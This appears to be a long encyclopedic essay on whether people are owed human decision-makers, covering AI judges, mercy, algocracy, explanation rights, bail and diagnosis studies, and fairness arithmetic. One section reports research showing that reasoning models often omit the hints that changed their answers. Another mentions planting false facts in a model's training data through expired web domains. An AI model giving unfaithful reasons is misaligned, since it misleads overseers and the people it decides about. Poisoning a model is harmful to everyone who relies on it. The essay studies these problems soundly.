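In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), the legal philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that role-reversibility is an ideal of democratic government but denies that it must apply to machines. He calls it a formal ideal, meaning one about how a society arranges its institutions, and argues that the arrangement exists to serve substantive ends. When all judges are human, the arrangement and the ends usually go together, so nobody needs to ask which of them matters. With a new technology, a society can have one without the other. If AI judges achieved the ends in another way, role-reversibility could be necessary only for human judges.

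When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice, the first child has a reason to cut fairly, because she might get the smaller piece. If a machine cuts the cake into exactly equal slices, it doesn't matter that the machine won't eat any. Similarly, being subject to the law discourages judges from being harsh toward others or lenient toward people like themselves. A machine with no career, friends or property might not need that discouragement.

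This reply works well for ends such as restraint and equal treatment, which a court can check in the results. It is less convincing for self-rule, because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think that self-rule partly means that citizens do the judging themselves. Similarly, friends who cook a meal together achieve something they wouldn't if a restaurant delivered an identical one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could respond that citizens also govern themselves when they write the laws, choose the machine and remain free to replace it. Most people already leave nearly all judging to a small profession and don't think they have stopped governing themselves. So the dispute depends on whether self-rule covers each judgment or only the system as a whole, and the monarch comparison doesn't settle that. Ebrahimi Afrouzi has his own doubts about AI judges, and his *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*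 argues that their outputs lack the kind of rationale a valid judicial decision needs.

### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) published an answer in the same journal on the same day, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy "even in principle". They call their reason for keeping human judges deontic, meaning it rests on duty rather than good results.

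In a February 2026 lecture, Brennan-Marquez distinguished justice, which concerns what people deserve, from mercy, which is undeserved and which legal rules cannot fully explain, according to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This distinction helps explain why mercy is hard to automate. If a program took two years off the sentence of every first offender who shows remorse, Daniel would qualify for the reduction, and granting it would be justice under a more lenient rule. The law school's summary describes mercy only as "far harder to automate", a weaker claim than the one from 2023.

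The weaker claim is easier to defend. A language model could read Daniel's file and propose seven years without applying an explicit rule or formula that entitled him to that sentence. If this still isn't mercy, the reason must be that nobody who could have been in Daniel's place chose to spare him. But then mercy is not an independent argument for role-reversibility, because the definition of mercy already includes it. The 2023 claim also needs qualifying, since a machine that could itself be a defendant could presumably show mercy.

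If role-reversibility matters because it leads to mercy, it serves an end that machines might achieve too, so Henderson and Brennan-Marquez may seem to have conceded Ebrahimi Afrouzi's main point. Whether their argument is then about outcomes depends on what mercy is. If mercy just means shorter sentences, a legislature could get more of it by instructing a machine to be lenient. But suppose a clerk's typing error releases Daniel from prison two years early. He serves no more time than he would have under a merciful judge, yet no one has shown him mercy. If Henderson and Brennan-Marquez value the act of sparing someone, and not only the years saved, their reason remains non-instrumental.

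Relying on human judges for mercy can still make some outcomes worse. Suppose 1,000 offenders each deserve nine years, and a machine gives all of them nine. Human judges show mercy to 50 and give them seven years, but mistakenly give another 50 eleven. A measure of accuracy would count all 100 of these sentences as errors. Mercy removes 100 years of prison and mistakes add 100, so the total is the same under either system. A defender of human judges has to justify the chance of mercy to the 50 people serving two undeserved years. That chance might be worth a few mistakes, but it becomes harder to justify as the machine's advantage grows.

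Legal theorists also disagree about whether judges should show mercy at all. In *Mercy in Context*, Gray (2024) lists opponents such as Jeffrie Murphy, who called it "a product of morally dangerous sentimentality", and Dan Markel, who thought it was unfair to both victims and offenders. Its defenders include the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Mercy may also go mostly to defendants who remind judges of themselves, which would be a problem for an argument based on equality. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI courts will shift people's values away from discretionary moral judgment and toward standardized, "codified" justice. If so, the public might come to miss mercy less, but it could still have lost something of value.

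Huq's objection that nobody has a right to mercy applies here too. At most, Daniel can claim a right to a judge who is able to show it. Mercy is also irrelevant to many of the decisions that people want a human to make. For example, a family that qualifies for housing aid wants what the law already promises it.

### The threat of algocracy

The legal philosopher John Danaher makes a democratic objection that doesn't depend on who judges. *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) uses "algocracy" for government in which computer algorithms structure and limit how people take part, whether or not officials still sign the decisions. Danaher's main concern is legitimacy, which gives a public process the right to impose its decisions by force. He treats the secret collection of personal data as a separate problem about privacy.

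Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. A court that tortured witnesses would be illegitimate even if torture made its verdicts more accurate, and a respectful procedure that led to terrible decisions would be no better. He then adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund against rule by experts, or epistocracy. Even if some people know best, others may be unable to understand the reasons for their decisions, and Estlund holds that a government must justify its procedures in terms that citizens can understand. Danaher's version says that:

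- legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and comprehend them;
- growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and comprehension;
- so that reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and criticize the factors a program uses to find likely tax evaders, though he doesn't expect them all to read code. Knowing that the program finds likely evaders more often than inspectors do is not enough, in his view. He expects governments to lose this openness gradually, as they adopt simple systems for good reasons and then build more complex ones on top.

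Human review might not help. A reviewer who cannot understand the system has little basis for overruling it, and relying on specialists to explain it shifts power to them. Danaher still doesn't recommend giving up the technology, because better tax collection pays for public services and a well-designed system might avoid some of the prejudice of human officials. He concludes that governments face a trade-off between results and public control, so large enough benefits could outweigh his objection, as they could Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's.

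The two objections apply to different systems. Suppose a published table fixes each sentence according to the crime and the offender's record, and a computer looks up the answer. Danaher would have little objection, because anyone could check Daniel's sentence by hand, but the system would fail role-reversibility because a computer could never be a defendant. Human judges who rely on an intuition they cannot explain satisfy role-reversibility but fail Danaher's test. His argument therefore gives people a reason to demand systems they can understand, and it supports a human decider only where the human is easier to understand than the machine.

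Chomanski (2022) doubts that human judges can reliably explain their decisions. He cites research in which bail judges said they weighed many factors, including defendants' ties to the community, but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. He also imagines a Queen Oona who judges criminal cases with advice from a sage who never explains it. Auditors find that Oona is more accurate with the sage than alone, and that the sage alone is more accurate still. Chomanski argues that if people would accept a skilled queen who cannot explain her good judgments, they should accept a queen who defers to the sage.

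A queen is an odd choice for testing a claim about democracy, since her subjects had no share in her decisions. Chomanski's evidence about real judges is more damaging to the claim, and so is his point that most real voters don't learn how their government makes decisions because a single vote is so unlikely to change anything. He infers that they may have little to lose from algocracy. But citizens can benefit from an understandable system even if they don't all understand it. A few journalists, lawyers or opposition politicians can find a fault and tell everyone else, which they can't do if no one can follow how the system works.

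Chomanski's own example shows why it is not enough that people could in theory understand an algorithm. A city opens a public consultation to everyone but holds it in a place they can reach only by helicopter. Learning how an algorithm works also takes time and money, and the poor, whom welfare and policing systems affect most, have the least of both.

Volkov (2025) makes a different criticism in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to further wrongs, such as officials failing in their obligations to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such obligations. He may be right about algorithms, but a minister who adopts one still has these obligations. If she cannot find out why the algorithm cuts off someone's benefits, she has failed in her duty to that person.

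### Banks and employers

These arguments concern courts and governments, but private companies make many of the decisions that Article 22 covers. When Elena's bank refuses her a loan, it is applying a lending policy that it set to make money, not a constraint that citizens have imposed on themselves.

Role-reversibility is easy to find in a bank, because loan officers borrow money too and another bank might turn them down. If being open to the same treatment were enough, Elena would have as good a claim to a human as Daniel does. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value role-reversibility because it makes a judgment part of collective self-rule. A loan officer's refusal was never part of that, so having a human decide at the bank would not provide what they value.

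Sparks and Jayaram use a bank as an example of automation that does not make people freer. If customers have no say in the system, cannot contest it and could not all accept its reasons, it only carries out the bankers' will. A loan officer who follows the bank's instructions does the same, so hiring one would not solve the problem. A law that let Elena challenge the refusal and limited the factors the bank could use would do more for her, whether a person or a program made the decision.

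Danaher limits his argument to public decisions, but he illustrates it with a private warehouse. Amazon used software to store goods wherever shelf space was free. Workers understood the system's purpose, but they could find an item only by following the route the software gave them. That may be unpleasant, but a company doesn't need democratic legitimacy to arrange its shelves, and workers can in principle leave, while citizens usually can't. A private system is more like government when people can't realistically leave it, for example when most lenders rely on the same agency's score.

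Private power of that kind is a reason to put the scoring system under public control, but it does not show that a human should decide each application. The democratic argument is slightly stronger for employment. A company could let a panel of co-workers, who could be fired themselves, decide whether to fire someone. Such a panel would resemble a jury much more than a personnel manager does. But an employee is entitled to one only if workplaces ought to be democratic, which is a much larger demand than a right not to be fired by a machine.

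## The view that people are owed reasons and a hearing, whoever decides

Suppose a warehouse's software dismisses Marta for missing her productivity target. She might be no happier if a panel of co-workers had made the decision. She wants to know how her employer calculated the figure and to have a chance to explain that she spent two of the weeks measured training new staff. Several writers think people who ask for a human decision mostly want things like these. On this view, institutions owe people reasons, a hearing and attention to their own case, and owe them a human decision-maker only if a machine can't provide these things.

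Greater machine accuracy does not weaken a person's claim to reasons, since people can reasonably ask why even a correct decision was made. But the claim to a human decision-maker could disappear if machines became good at explaining and listening, regardless of their accuracy.

### A right to contest

In the United States, most proposals for regulating AI would have governments or companies check whole systems, for example through audits. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that besides these checks, people need an individual right to challenge decisions, modeled on due process. Huq, by contrast, prefers audits to individual appeals.

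One of the systems they study is the Fair Credit Billing Act, an American law on disputed credit card charges. A cardholder who finds a charge she never made can write to the card company, which must investigate and either correct the bill or explain why it thinks the charge is right. Companies handle these disputes without a court, and the law does not require a person to investigate, so a right to contest can exist without a right to a human decision.

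*Challenging the Machine*, which is about AI in government, argues that the U.S. Constitution already requires that people be able to contest many official decisions. They must be able to learn why the government is making a decision and respond in a way that suits their abilities and circumstances. A claimant who reads poorly may need a conversation instead of a form, but that conversation can now be with a language model.

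### What people need an explanation for

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence an institution's rules, plan their lives around them, and get mistakes corrected. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody tells him what he is accused of or how the court works. Vredenburgh thinks the interest supports a right wherever an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it, which can include private lenders as well as the state.

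She argues that a bare fact about the decision is not enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would struggle to challenge a "red" score unless the employer told them why it thought the test mattered for the job.

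Vredenburgh thinks an institution has to state its rule and the reasons for it, but usually need not reveal what actually led the decider to a particular decision. Her example is an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The program would treat him as earning A$1,000 every fortnight and demand money back. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people like him could show the mistake without anyone tracing how the program had handled their files.

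None of this requires a human to make the decision, and Vredenburgh says the same right applies against opaque bureaucracies. But she does want people to have free expert help. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, applicants the state rejected for "failure to cooperate" could no longer call a caseworker to ask which form was missing. Vredenburgh would let AI systems give this help in some lower-stakes cases, but thinks the argument for human experts is stronger when a decision can seriously harm someone.

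### Tasioulas's four steps

Tasioulas asks for more than Vredenburgh. He thinks a judge's decision fully respects the people subject to it only if the law itself led the judge to that decision. He therefore makes four demands of an explanation:

1. It must exist and be available. The makers of a complex system may not know why it reached a result, or may keep what they know secret.
2. Ordinary people must be able to understand it.
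3. It must justify the decision. Researchers found that an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which explains its answers but is no reason to call an animal a wolf.
4. The justification must have helped cause the decision.

Tasioulas was mainly thinking of systems that find statistical patterns, such as Lex Machina, which predicts the results of patent suits partly from the names of the judges and law firms. A language model can come much closer to meeting the first three demands. If Daniel asks why he should serve nine years for armed robbery, the model can write an opinion in plain English that cites the sentencing guidelines and responds to his lawyer's arguments.

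The fourth demand is harder to meet. Tasioulas compares a justification that had no influence on the result to "fool's gold". Volokh's AI judge could produce such a justification, because Volokh asks it for reasons that support its decision rather than the reasons that led to it.

Suppose the opinion says Daniel deserves nine years because he pointed a gun at a shopkeeper, but what actually raised the sentence from seven years was his home address. His lawyer could spend the whole appeal arguing about the gun and never challenge the real cause. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes this as the difference between a faithful explanation and a merely plausible one. Many techniques for explaining opaque models change the input slightly and record how the output changes, and several contradictory explanations may fit the same model. Courts could insist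 on simpler models that experts can inspect directly, but this might reduce accuracy and could rule out language models. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when AI only assists a judge, but the paper points out that the Act doesn't settle whether the explanation must be faithful.

A merely plausible explanation still has some use, because an appeal court can check whether the gun justifies nine years under the guidelines and reduce the sentence if it does not. But the court cannot learn from the opinion whether the model would have given seven years to a man from a different neighborhood.

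In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) thinks the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. An audit of outcomes could show that criminal sentences vary by neighborhood, but it would help Marta less, because she needs to know what went into her productivity figure before she can dispute it.

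### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that no AI judge of the kind now in use could meet the fourth demand. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, he imagines a creature that predicts human judges' opinions word for word from patterns in earlier texts. It orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, in an opinion identical to the one a human judge would have written. If Tom asks for the basis of the decision, the true answer is that certain words tend to appear together in certain texts, which is no reason for Tom to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks a valid legal decision needs the right rationale as well as the right result. He argues that AI systems also decide by correlation, so better technology would only make their predictions more accurate.

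His argument does not depend on AI judges making mistakes, lacking consciousness or being impossible to understand. He also argues that the basis of a decision matters even when the result is defensible, since in many disputes the law allows several outcomes and the court's choice is right partly because the court weighed reasons to reach it. A human reviewer could supply a sincere justification for each AI decision, but only by deciding the case again, which would make the AI redundant.

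The weak point is the claim that a system that works by correlation cannot also respond to reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that a judge can reason even though brain cells carry out the process, because the two descriptions apply at different levels. Something similar might be true of a language model, with word prediction as the lower-level description. He answers that algorithms, unlike minds, are nothing more than their underlying processes, but that is the point a critic would dispute. In Posner and Saran's simulated war crimes appeal, changing the precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. This is some evidence that a legal consideration influenced the result, though it does not show that the model treated precedent as a reason.

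Ebrahimi Afrouzi also says that an AI system only ever predicts what people would regard as correct. This describes a program that learned to flag hate speech from moderators' past decisions well. It is less accurate for a model trained to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, since the proof has to be valid whatever people think of it. But most legal questions have no such check, so his description may still suit an AI judge.

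### Whether people are owed reasons at all

Huq doubts that states generally owe people reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court usually gives none when it declines to hear a case, and a trial judge may overrule an objection without explanation. Legislatures can change people's lives through statutes that contain no justification. Huq argues that a state could not carry out its basic tasks if it had to give full reasons for everything.

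These examples show that there is no general duty to give reasons, but a court could still owe them when it imprisons someone, as could an agency when it stops someone's benefits. Huq replies to this narrower claim that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they designed the system. Because those reasons are fixed in advance, officials cannot easily change them to suit a particular person.

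That is a good answer to the fear that a machine's decision is arbitrary. It is less helpful to Elena, whose bank refused her a loan because of an old default. She already knows that banks prefer borrowers who repay, but she needs to know how much the default counted against her. The designers of a machine-learning system may never have chosen that weight.

Huq also thinks a hearing often achieves little. Many laws specify in advance which facts matter, as a speed limit does, so a driver caught doing 60 in a 50 zone gains nothing by describing how carefully she drives. Even a vague standard, such as whether a defendant is dangerous, tends to turn into more specific rules as officials apply it to thousands of cases.

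He is right that a closed rule leaves little room for new considerations, but a decision-maker can still apply it to the wrong facts. Catherine Taylor needed the housing authority to notice that the convictions attributed to her belonged to other women, not to make an exception to its rule about convictions. Likewise, the driver can say that the camera photographed someone else's car.

### Judging the individual

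Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that only human judgment can really serve individual justice, the ideal of assessing each case on its own merits without generalizing from other cases. A machine-learning system has to generalize because it applies patterns from past cases to new ones.

One answer, as with Susienka's objection to statistics, is that humans generalize too, and that a machine can consider whatever individual information it receives. Huq gives this answer and adds that governments already rely on population statistics when they require seat belts and school vaccinations. He sees no obvious objection to using such statistics for predictions about bail. Taken literally, Binns's ideal would also count against human judges who follow precedent.

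Huq accepts that statistics can be the wrong kind of evidence when an institution is deciding what someone did. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith about a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out of the room, infers from this that the screen is blue now. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue. If the screen was in fact another color, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend's mistake needs explaining, perhaps by color blindness, because only the friend's belief depended on the screen's actual color.

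The same distinction applies to welfare fraud. A program might accuse a claimant because 90 percent of people with similar records had committed fraud, which is like the owner's guess. A bank statement showing wages he never declared is more like the friend's observation. An agency should want something like the bank statement before it punishes him. But programs and officials can each use either kind of evidence, so this version of individual justice gives people a claim to be judged on evidence about their own conduct, whether by a human or a machine.

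### Testing a model's stated reasons

Language models write out reasons, so researchers can test whether those reasons match what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favored one answer. When a hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 percent. Someone reading the reasoning would usually not have learned that a hint had changed the answer.

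In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on ordinary questions without hints. They asked whether one thing was bigger than another, then swapped the two and asked again. Some models repeatedly answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a reasonable-looking argument each time. In a revised version of the paper, the rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

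Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better on the second test because the two tests measure different things. Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions across all their pairs of questions, while the Anthropic researchers looked only at cases where a hint had already changed the answer. The hint test is closer to Daniel's problem, since his address might affect his sentence without appearing in the opinion. Newer models may have different rates, but a court could use the same method on any of them. It could rerun Daniel's file with a different address, several times to allow for random variation. If the sentence consistently changed and the opinions never mentioned the address, the stated reasons would be incomplete. However, someone would have to suspect the address before the court could test for it.

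Another approach is to design the system so that the stated reasons must produce the result. Suppose Elena's bank publishes a rule that it refuses anyone with an unpaid default above €500. A language model reads her file only to establish whether she has one, and a simple program applies the rule. The published rule then causes the refusal, and Elena can contest the model's finding by showing that she has paid. Tasioulas accepts that systems that apply rules stated in ordinary language might solve the problem of explanation, but he would still object that they cannot answer for their decisions. This design is much harder to use for sentencing, because a court may not be able to state in advance everything that should matter.

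### Whether human judges would pass

An experiment on American federal judges suggests that many of them would fail the same test. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave about thirty judges the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran later adapted for GPT-4o. They varied the precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's characteristics. Tasioulas fears this kind of mismatch between decisions and stated reasons from machines. The sample was small, however, and the case was simulated.

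Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that showing human judges are just as bad would not justify AI judges, because it would discredit both. He also thinks conscious reasoning does guide human judges, even if they sometimes misjudge their own motives. He finds juries harder to defend, since jurors may reach the same verdict for different reasons. He suggests that each juror still has a rationale, or that juries only settle facts, for which correlations may be good enough. He isn't sure either answer works, and accepts that his argument may have to exclude jury trials.

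A judge can be capable of deciding for the reasons she gives and still give Daniel a false explanation, so Tasioulas's reply that human courts are at least capable of better does not help here. The important questions are how often judges and machines give their real reasons, and whether the person affected can find out. Machines have an advantage on the second question, because Daniel's lawyer could rerun his case with one fact changed if the court allowed access to the model, whereas a judge asked to sentence him again would remember the first hearing. A right to contest an AI's decision should therefore include the right to run such tests.

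## Evidence on whether AI deciders are more accurate and less biased

Whether machines make fewer mistakes than people depends on the machine, the people and the decision. Most fraud accusations from Michigan's MiDAS system were false. In October 2026, Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system got very hard medical cases right more than twice as often as the doctors who attempted them. A defendant can't infer much from either result about whether to prefer a machine at a bail hearing.

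### Bail in New York

For years, the best-known evidence that a program could outperform officials came from bail decisions. After an arrest, an American judge decides, often within minutes, whether to jail the defendant until trial. New York judges were supposed to base this decision only on the risk that the defendant would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program on some of the records to predict who would miss a court date, using the charge and the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race.

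It is hard to tell whether such a program does better than the judges. Court records show whether released defendants came back, but nobody knows what the jailed ones would have done, so the data cannot show whether a program that would have released them was right. Lenders and employers have the same problem, since Elena's bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

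Kleinberg and colleagues could partly solve this because New York courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter colleague releases 80, the researchers can have the program choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80 people free in each group. Records show how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release, so the researchers can count how many of the program's 80 missed court. If fewer did than in the strict judge's group, the program chose better than the strict judge.

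The program chose better. The study's headline figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the program ranked all the defendants from the beginning. It could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" in the New York results mostly means missing a court date, but violent crime fell too.

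These headline figures are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges. The program would have released some people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved by looking at similar defendants whom judges released. But a judge may have noticed something that the file left out, such as that a defendant was drunk in court. The jailed defendants could then be riskier than the released defendants who seemed similar, and the simulation would be too favorable to the program.

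In a 2024 paper on New York's bail decisions, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News. That figure is a minimum, so the remaining judges may make such mistakes too. The estimate suggests that a defendant's reason to prefer a program may depend on which judge he would otherwise get.

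Whether AI is more accurate also depends on the program. A court that reads about the New York study cannot buy the program the researchers built, and may end up with a worse one. COMPAS, the tool used in Eric Loomis's case, draws on more than 130 variables, yet *Psychological AI* reports that it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. This shows that a tool can be complicated, expensive and widely used without being especially accurate. It does not show that judges are better than COMPAS, because the workers might have outperformed judges too.

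### Diagnosing hard cases

Medicine offers more recent evidence, and a clearer standard, because doctors often find out eventually what was wrong with a patient. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, and announced the results in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The test combined 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published with a second group of more ordinary cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main figures:

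| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Earlier medical AI usually received all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, but MAI-DxO has to gather this information itself. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system decides what to ask, then which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive. It does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts who discuss the case.

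*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model with access to the full file then answered questions, but it revealed a finding only if the doctor or AI asked for it specifically. If they ordered a medical test the patient's real doctors never ran, the model made up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians reviewed 508 of the replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

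A second language model graded the final answers on a five-point scale. An answer counted as correct if it scored at least four, meaning that the patient's treatment would have been much the same. Physicians checked 112 of these grades and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict. There is little reason to think that the grading produced the gap.

The choice of human competitors is more open to criticism. The physicians were generalists working alone. A hospital would normally send cases like these to specialists or a team, and Microsoft tested neither. Changing the rules to let physicians look things up raised their score on the hard cases by 14 points, and a colleague to consult might have raised it further. The gap was smaller on the more typical cases, at 33 points compared with 47, and it could be smaller still for ordinary complaints that both doctors and machines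 nearly always diagnose correctly.

A simulated patient is also easier to question than a real one, who may forget a symptom or lie about drinking. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients who talk to it with physicians' assessments. For now, the *Science* study is strong evidence that AI diagnoses better than a generalist working alone from the same kind of information. If the emergency result held in a hospital, a patient who insisted on such a doctor instead of the AI would raise her chance of a wrong diagnosis from 20 to 53 percent.

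### Questions of law

In the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-4o, the model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarizes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a follow-up on choice of law, the question of which state's or country's law governs a cross-border dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors. The AI models applied the governing rules correctly every time.

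This result is easier to interpret than the one from the war crimes appeal, because misreading the facts of a choice-of-law dispute is hard to defend as mercy or wisdom. If the law gives a definite answer, a judge who reaches a different one has made an error in much the same sense as a doctor who misses a tumor. So there is now good evidence that language models are more accurate than judges on at least some technical legal questions.

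Posner is more skeptical about what this means for judging in general. Studies have found that law students also apply the law rigidly, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks AI models have learned the "official story" of the law, the formal reasoning judges publish, but not what actually drives their decisions.

The comparison with students works only if experience makes judges depart from the rules for good reasons. It probably does sometimes, such as when a judge has seen a rule produce absurd results in earlier cases. But experience can also teach judges shortcuts and prejudices, and the errors in the choice-of-law experiment were not thoughtful exceptions to the rules. A machine that has learned only the official account of the law might therefore judge technical questions better than an experienced judge, but it might do worse when that account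 leaves out something important.

These experiments also used fixed case files, whereas real litigants have a reason to mislead the court. At a panel that Harvard Law School covered, one speaker cited a paper by Google researchers on planting false facts in a language model. Spending as little as $60 on expired web domains and filling them with misleading material could be enough to affect the model's training data. A lawyer can mislead a human judge in one case, but someone who corrupts a widely used model could affect thousands. A court would need to know how accurate the model remains when people are trying to deceive it.

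### More accurate at what?

Every comparison of this kind measures accuracy against a target that somebody chose. In the bail study, the main target was appearing in court. A defendant who misses a hearing because he cannot get time off work counts the same as one who flees the state, though few judges would be equally willing to jail both. Because judges may also care about other things, such as violence or racial inequity, Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the program did worse on those. It did not, but a program tested only against its own target could do worse on other measures without the test showing it.

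The records that supply the target may also be misleading. Suppose half of all released defendants in each of two neighborhoods commit another crime, but the police catch 80 percent of those who do in one neighborhood and 40 percent in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 40 and 20 percent. A program trained on them will rate people from the heavily policed neighborhood as twice as risky, and it will appear accurate when tested against the same records. An official who rated both groups as equally risky would look less accurate on that test but would be closer to the truth.

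A similar problem arises in hiring. An employer might train a program to predict which applicants will get good ratings from their managers. If the managers underrate women, a program that predicts the ratings perfectly will underrate women too.

Better records would help with these problems, but they would not help determine what someone deserves. Daniel's nine-year sentence for armed robbery is supposed to be what he deserves, and nothing that happens afterward will reveal whether it was. If he robs another shop when he gets out, that shows he was still dangerous, but it doesn't show that he deserved twelve years for the first robbery.

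Reasonableness raises a milder version of the same problem. If seven out of ten judges think a driver was careless, a program that agrees with them matches the majority. It would be strange to say that the other three made an error in the way a doctor does when a biopsy proves her wrong. There may be a right answer that the three failed to see, but there is no test like a biopsy to settle it.

A decider can still make mistakes about such questions. A judge might misread the file or overlook a statute, and a model might change its answer when someone reverses the order of the parties' arguments. Researchers can count errors like these without agreeing on how long Daniel should serve. A machine that made fewer of them would be better in that respect, but its sentences would not necessarily be more just.

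### Less biased in which sense?

In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that the scores were equally reliable for both groups, since Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both sides had a point, because they were using different measures of bias.

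The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Her result applies to any tool that sorts people into those it flags as likely to reoffend and those it does not, and it uses four quantities:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group who would reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
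- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who would not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

They are related as follows:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is because the tool correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that the tool flags wrongly. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who would not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

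Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people would reoffend. The tool correctly flags 350 of them. Because 70 percent of its flags are correct, it must flag 500 people in all, including 150 of the 500 who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30 percent. In the second group the base rate is 0.25, so 250 people would reoffend. The tool correctly flags 175 of them and flags 250 people in all, including 75 of the 750 who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 10 percent.

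Flagged people are therefore equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person who would not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in the first group. The designers can lower the false positive rate in the first group only if flags become more reliable there than in the second group, or if the tool misses more of the first group's reoffenders.

The same arithmetic applies to judges who sort defendants into the same two categories, so nobody can say whether a machine is less biased than a judge without choosing a measure. The machine's false positive rates might be more equal across groups than the judge's, while its flags are less equally reliable. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care most about the false positive rate, because it is his chance of being jailed needlessly. An official who has to act on a flag has more reason to care about how often flagged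 defendants reoffend.

Greater accuracy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the tool improves to a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rate falls to 10 percent for the first group and about 3.3 percent for the second. Both groups are better off, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to less than 7. But harmless people in the first group are still three times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

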